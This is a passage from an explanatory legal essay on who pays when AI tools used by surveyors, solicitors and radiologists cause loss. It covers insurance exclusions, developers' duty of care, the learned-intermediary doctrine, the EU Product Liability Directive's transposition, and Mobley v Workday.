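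Insurance policies that do not mention AI also carry risks. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a September 2026 report that found the market split, with no clear standard, and warned of disputes over such policies. Clyde & Co see the same danger in British healthcare and advise insurers to address AI explicitly. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach than broad exclusions, which he said could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

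Solicitors' clients and third parties in England have much better protection, because the SRA decides what a firm's compulsory insurance must cover. The policy must provide at least £2 million or £3 million of cover for each claim, depending on the type of firm. It must cover employees as well as owners, and continue for six years after a firm closes. Insurers may use only the exclusions on a fixed list, which doesn't include AI. The list allows an exclusion for cyber incidents, but a 2021 SRA paper on the wording provided that this exclusion must not reduce cover for a firm's civil liability, including where the firm had used automated technology.

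The insurer also cannot cancel the policy on the ground that the firm misled it. Suppose a law firm says on its application that it does not use AI, then sends a lender an AI-written letter that causes a loss. If the firm is liable to the lender, the insurer has to pay, but it can then seek repayment from the people who knew about the false statement. The policy does not cover fines, so the firm would have to pay any disciplinary fine itself.

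When one fault harms many people, the amount they recover can depend on how many claims the insurer must cover. Suppose a firm's AI tool drops a legacy from 100 wills, and 100 intended beneficiaries lose £50,000 each, or £5 million in total. The rules let an insurer treat similar mistakes in related matters as one claim. A £3 million limit would then leave each beneficiary with £30,000. But in *AIG Europe v Woodman* (2017), the Supreme Court held that matters are related only if they are connected with one another in some way. The wills of 100 strangers probably are not, so each beneficiary should have a separate limit and recover in full.

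Outsiders would benefit if other professions adopted a similar fixed list. Insurers would charge more, and might refuse to insure firms with poor controls over AI. Such a refusal could be useful when a firm cannot show how it checks its tools, but it could also force a small firm with sound methods and no spare money to close.

An exclusion can also discourage honest records, because a surveyor whose policy excludes AI has a reason not to record using an AI valuation tool, and a firm has a reason not to ask about it. The buyer may then struggle to prove what went wrong, and if the buyer does prove it, the insurer may refuse to pay. The RICS rule on disclosing insurance cover for AI protects only clients, so the buyer may not learn of an exclusion until after winning the case.

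## When does the maker of the AI system share the liability?

If the surveyor has no money or insurance, the flat's buyer may try to sue the company that built the valuation tool. A surveyor who does pay the buyer will want that company to cover some of the amount. Both claims usually depend on whether the company was itself liable to the buyer.

### Suing the developer directly

In English law, whether the developer shares liability depends largely on how specialised the tool is. A&O Shearman report the UKJT's view that the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain errors, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. Whittaker goes further, writing that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is "likely to be liable". The patient would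 still have to prove that the developer was careless.

What the developer can reasonably leave to radiologists depends on whether they can detect the error. If a tool sometimes attaches its report to the wrong patient's scan, the radiologist can spot the mistake from the name at the top. If it misses small tumours behind the ribs, where radiologists often miss them too, a second look offers little protection. A developer that discovers this in testing should fix the fault or tell hospitals.

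The developer of a general-purpose model will usually owe no duty for uses that it could not foresee or that nobody has tested properly, but Mandagere notes that it may owe one when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. A company that advertised its chatbot to radiologists and published its scores on chest scans would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

The UKJT also thinks a developer is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks. That seems to punish responsible companies, but A&O Shearman reply that a developer who stops updating its product makes harm more likely, and may breach its duty if a court finds it owed one anyway.

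The flat's buyer has a harder claim than the patient because the loss is purely financial. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, which summarises the January 2026 draft, the developer must have assumed responsibility to the claimant. The developer will generally need to know that someone is likely to act on the information for a known purpose. A company that sells a mortgage valuation tool knows the purpose and can probably guess that buyers rely on the figures. But it gives its figure to a surveyor, who is supposed to judge it before adopting it as their professional opinion, so the buyer would probably lose.

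### Proving what went wrong inside the tool

A claimant must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct how the system behaved. Experiments can sometimes provide the evidence. Suppose a badly trained tool misses 30 of every 100 tumours, and a properly trained one would have missed 10 of the same 30. The bad training then accounts for two-thirds of the misses, so it probably caused any particular one. If the better tool would have missed 20 of the 30, the bad training accounts for only one-third, and the patient fails the ordinary test, which requires proof that the carelessness probably caused the harm.

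The UKJT suggests that courts might relax that test where the system's opacity makes proof impossible. It draws on *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. Courts have not applied this exception outside personal injury, so it is more likely to help the patient than the flat's buyer.

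Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the drafters' view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A developer might argue that the system's own decision broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm, but the drafters compare AI with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually release a careless adult from liability. The more a system does without human input, the more likely the developer is to be liable.

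### When does the adviser's failure to check release the developer?

Developers of decision-support AI have an obvious defence, because it is sold on the understanding that a professional will check its output. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which founded the modern law of negligence, Lord Atkin based a manufacturer's duty partly on there being no reasonable possibility that anyone would examine the goods before they reached the consumer.

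Later courts have held some defendants liable even though someone else should have checked. In *Clay v AJ Crump & Sons* (1964), an architect accepted a demolition contractor's assurance that a wall was safe and did not inspect it. The builders who took over the site did not inspect the wall properly either, and it collapsed on one of their workers. The Court of Appeal held all three liable and assigned 42% of the responsibility to the architect, 38% to the demolition contractor and 20% to the builders.

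A maker's liability can depend on whether the person who kept a defective product in use knew about the danger or failed to notice it. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), a badly hardened chisel had already splintered once. The employer's supervisor knew this but kept it in use, and it splintered again and injured a worker's eye. The judge held that the supervisor's decision had broken the chain of causation, so the company responsible for the hardening was not liable.

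A radiologist who carelessly overlooks a visible error by an AI tool is likely to share liability with the developer. If the radiologist has read a notice that the tool misses tumours in patients with metal implants, but relies on it for such a patient anyway, the developer may not be liable at all. If no reasonable check would have exposed the error, the failure to check did not cause the harm, and the patient's only good claim may be against the developer.

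### The American doctor as learned intermediary

American courts apply the learned-intermediary doctrine to prescription drugs and many medical devices. Under this doctrine, a manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it does not excuse manufacturing defects.

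Under this doctrine, a doctor's failure to read warnings can protect the manufacturer from liability. In *Motus v Pfizer* (2004), a widow argued that Pfizer should have warned more strongly that an antidepressant could increase the risk of suicide. The prescribing doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did give. A federal appeals court rejected her claim because she could not show that a stronger warning would have changed anything. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer would be less likely to be held liable for an inadequate warning when the doctor had ignored the warnings it gave.

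Other courts require patients to prove less. In *Himes v Somatics* (2024), about a device for electroconvulsive therapy, the California Supreme Court held that a patient need not prove that the doctor would have changed the recommendation. The patient can instead prove that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The UKJT cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which a woman's breast implant had ruptured, as an example of how liability can divide between doctor and supplier. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the manufacturer could not rely on the surgeon as an intermediary, because it had not told the surgeon what it knew about ruptures. The woman did not have to prove that the surgeon would have passed the warning on.

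The comparison between drugs and AI works only if the developer tells the doctor something useful. A drug label can list known side effects and how common they are. A radiologist can't use the statement "AI can make mistakes" to decide which scans to recheck. A warning that the tool missed 22% of tumours smaller than five millimetres in testing, compared with 4% of larger ones, would give the doctor something to act on and the developer a much better defence.

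### Getting some of the money back

An English adviser who has compensated a third party can seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 if the developer is liable to the same third party for the same damage. The court then divides the loss according to what is just and equitable. If a hospital pays a patient £600,000 for a missed tumour and the court finds the developer 40% responsible, the hospital recovers £240,000 from the developer.

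The surveyor probably cannot use this route. If the developer owed the buyer no duty, it was never liable to the buyer, and the surveyor has nobody to share the £50,000 with. The surveyor would have to sue under its own contract with the developer instead.

That contract may include a warranty of accuracy. HSF Kramer explain that if the system falls short of the warranted level, the developer is in breach however careful it was. But such warranties tend to concern performance across many cases. If the company promised that 95% of valuations would be within 10% of the sale price, one flat overvalued by £50,000 does not prove a breach. The surveyor would need results for hundreds of flats, which only the company has.

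### How contracts return the loss to the adviser

Contracts often matter more than any of these rules. Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, advises businesses to negotiate warranties, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) and liability caps (limits on how much one side can recover from the other) before a dispute arises. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that contract terms can also limit a contribution claim. If the hospital had accepted a £50,000 cap that covered such claims, it would recover that sum instead of £240,000. The patient could still sue the developer for the full loss because the patient has not agreed to the cap.

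Standard terms can be much less generous. OpenAI's American terms for individual users, dated December 2024, required users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A surveyor paying $20 a month would have recovered at most $240. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan similarly leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

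A company that builds a professional tool on someone else's model can owe its customer more than it can recover from its supplier, a position A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". Suppose it accepts liability of up to £1 million to a hospital, but its supplier accepts only up to £10,000. The company has to absorb or insure the £990,000 difference, even if the fault was in the underlying model.

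English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a company's standard terms. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate how many people would pay a local tax, so it set the tax too low. ICL's contract limited its liability to £100,000, but ICL had £50 million of insurance and a much stronger bargaining position than the council. The Court of Appeal would not let ICL rely on the cap. A small surveying firm could make a similar argument, although it may lose this protection if foreign law governs the contract.

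Warnings also shift the loss towards the adviser. The developer can use them as evidence that it took care, and a court can reduce the damages awarded to a user who ignored them.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under EU law, an injured person may soon be able to claim compensation from a developer without proving carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The previous rules still apply to older products.

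Only individuals can claim, but they need not have bought or used the product, so a patient can claim over software that a hospital chose. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the old €500 threshold for property damage disappears.

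The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier in two ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form the claimant can understand where that is appropriate. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
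- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company has to disprove it.

The developer cannot exclude this liability by contract or pay the patient less because the doctor should have caught the error, although it may seek a contribution from the doctor under national law. In both respects the directive is better for patients than the American doctrine. Developers keep some defences, including, in most member states, that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude that defence.

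Advisers do not normally become manufacturers by using AI. In Januschewsky's view, a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT remains liable only under the existing rules. But a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA. A surveying firm that put its name on a defect-spotting app and sold it to homeowners could be liable if the app missed a dangerous balcony.

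The directive would not help the buyer of the £300,000 flat, even if the flat were in Berlin. The tool injured nobody and damaged no property. The buyer only paid too much, and the directive's preamble excludes pure economic loss. Sweden's bill makes a narrow exception for financial loss caused by lost or corrupted data (Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026)), but a wrong valuation does not corrupt the buyer's data. The preamble also excludes discrimination that causes no other damage, so a job applicant rejected by a biased tool has no claim under the directive either.

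### Which countries are ready?

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. The table gives the position in some of them.

| State | Progress |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law in December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law in June 2026 |
| Croatia | Amended its existing law in July 2026 |
| Germany | Parliament passed the law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October |
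| Sweden | A parliamentary committee backed the bill in November 2026, with a planned start on 1 January 2027 |
| Austria | Consultation on a draft ended on 12 November 2026, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December |

In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company. But national courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

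The directive does not bind the United Kingdom, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable without fault for injury and some property damage. The Act probably does not cover pure software, so a patient might have a claim if a faulty program came built into a scanner but not if the hospital used the same program online. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, proposes to end this difference by treating AI systems as products however a company supplies them. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect for cases with exceptional problems of proof. None of its main proposals would compensate someone for overpaying for a flat. The Law Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027.

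### Mobley v Workday

American discrimination law offers another way to hold a developer liable when its tool causes no physical harm. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1.50am, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

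Workday argued that it was not the plaintiff's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The employers had allegedly given Workday a traditional part of hiring, which was deciding which applicants to reject and which to put forward. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria. She rejected the separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated intentionally.

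In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. The judge considered whether their claims were similar enough to handle together, but did not decide whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

The agency theory suits a vendor whose tool rejects applicants before a person sees them, but it suits the valuation company much less well because a surveyor still signs the report. The theory also depends on statutes that forbid discrimination, and would not create a general duty to give accurate advice. It can apply to human advisers too. In *Raines v U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a company that carried out medical screening for employers could be directly liable to applicants under the state's discrimination law.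 In *Kapfunde*, by contrast, the applicant had no claim in negligence against the doctor who assessed her.

### Should developers bear more of the loss?

The best argument for stricter liability is that a developer can correct an error for everyone. Suppose 2,000 surveyors use a tool to value 100,000 flats a year, and a fault makes it overvalue 400 of them by £50,000 each, so buyers overpay by £20 million. The average surveyor encounters the fault once every five years and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The developer could find it by comparing the tool's valuations with later sale prices across the country.

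European politicians are divided over when the maker should share liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not give injured people a right to compensation.

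The main objection to making developers share liability is that only the adviser knows how the output will be used. A general-purpose chatbot may receive the same question about property prices from a surveyor writing a mortgage report and from a curious neighbour. The Law Gazette quotes Matthew Lavy, one of the UKJT's drafters, as saying that in the real world there is a user, "someone who has decided to deploy AI". The user can also cause the error, for example by entering the wrong floor area. If developers paid for every such mistake, advisers would have less reason to check.

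This is a good objection to strict liability for general-purpose models, but a weak one when a company designs, tests and sells a tool for valuing mortgaged homes. That company knows what the valuation is for and roughly how much a buyer can lose. It should owe ordinary home buyers a duty of care over faults that a competent surveyor's checks would not reveal. The surveyor would remain responsible for errors those checks should catch, and the two would share the loss when both were careless.

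English courts probably would not impose such a duty today, but it would not expose the developer to an unlimited class of claimants. A small software company still could not pay £20 million for a single fault, so to protect buyers, the law would also need to require developers of these tools to carry insurance.
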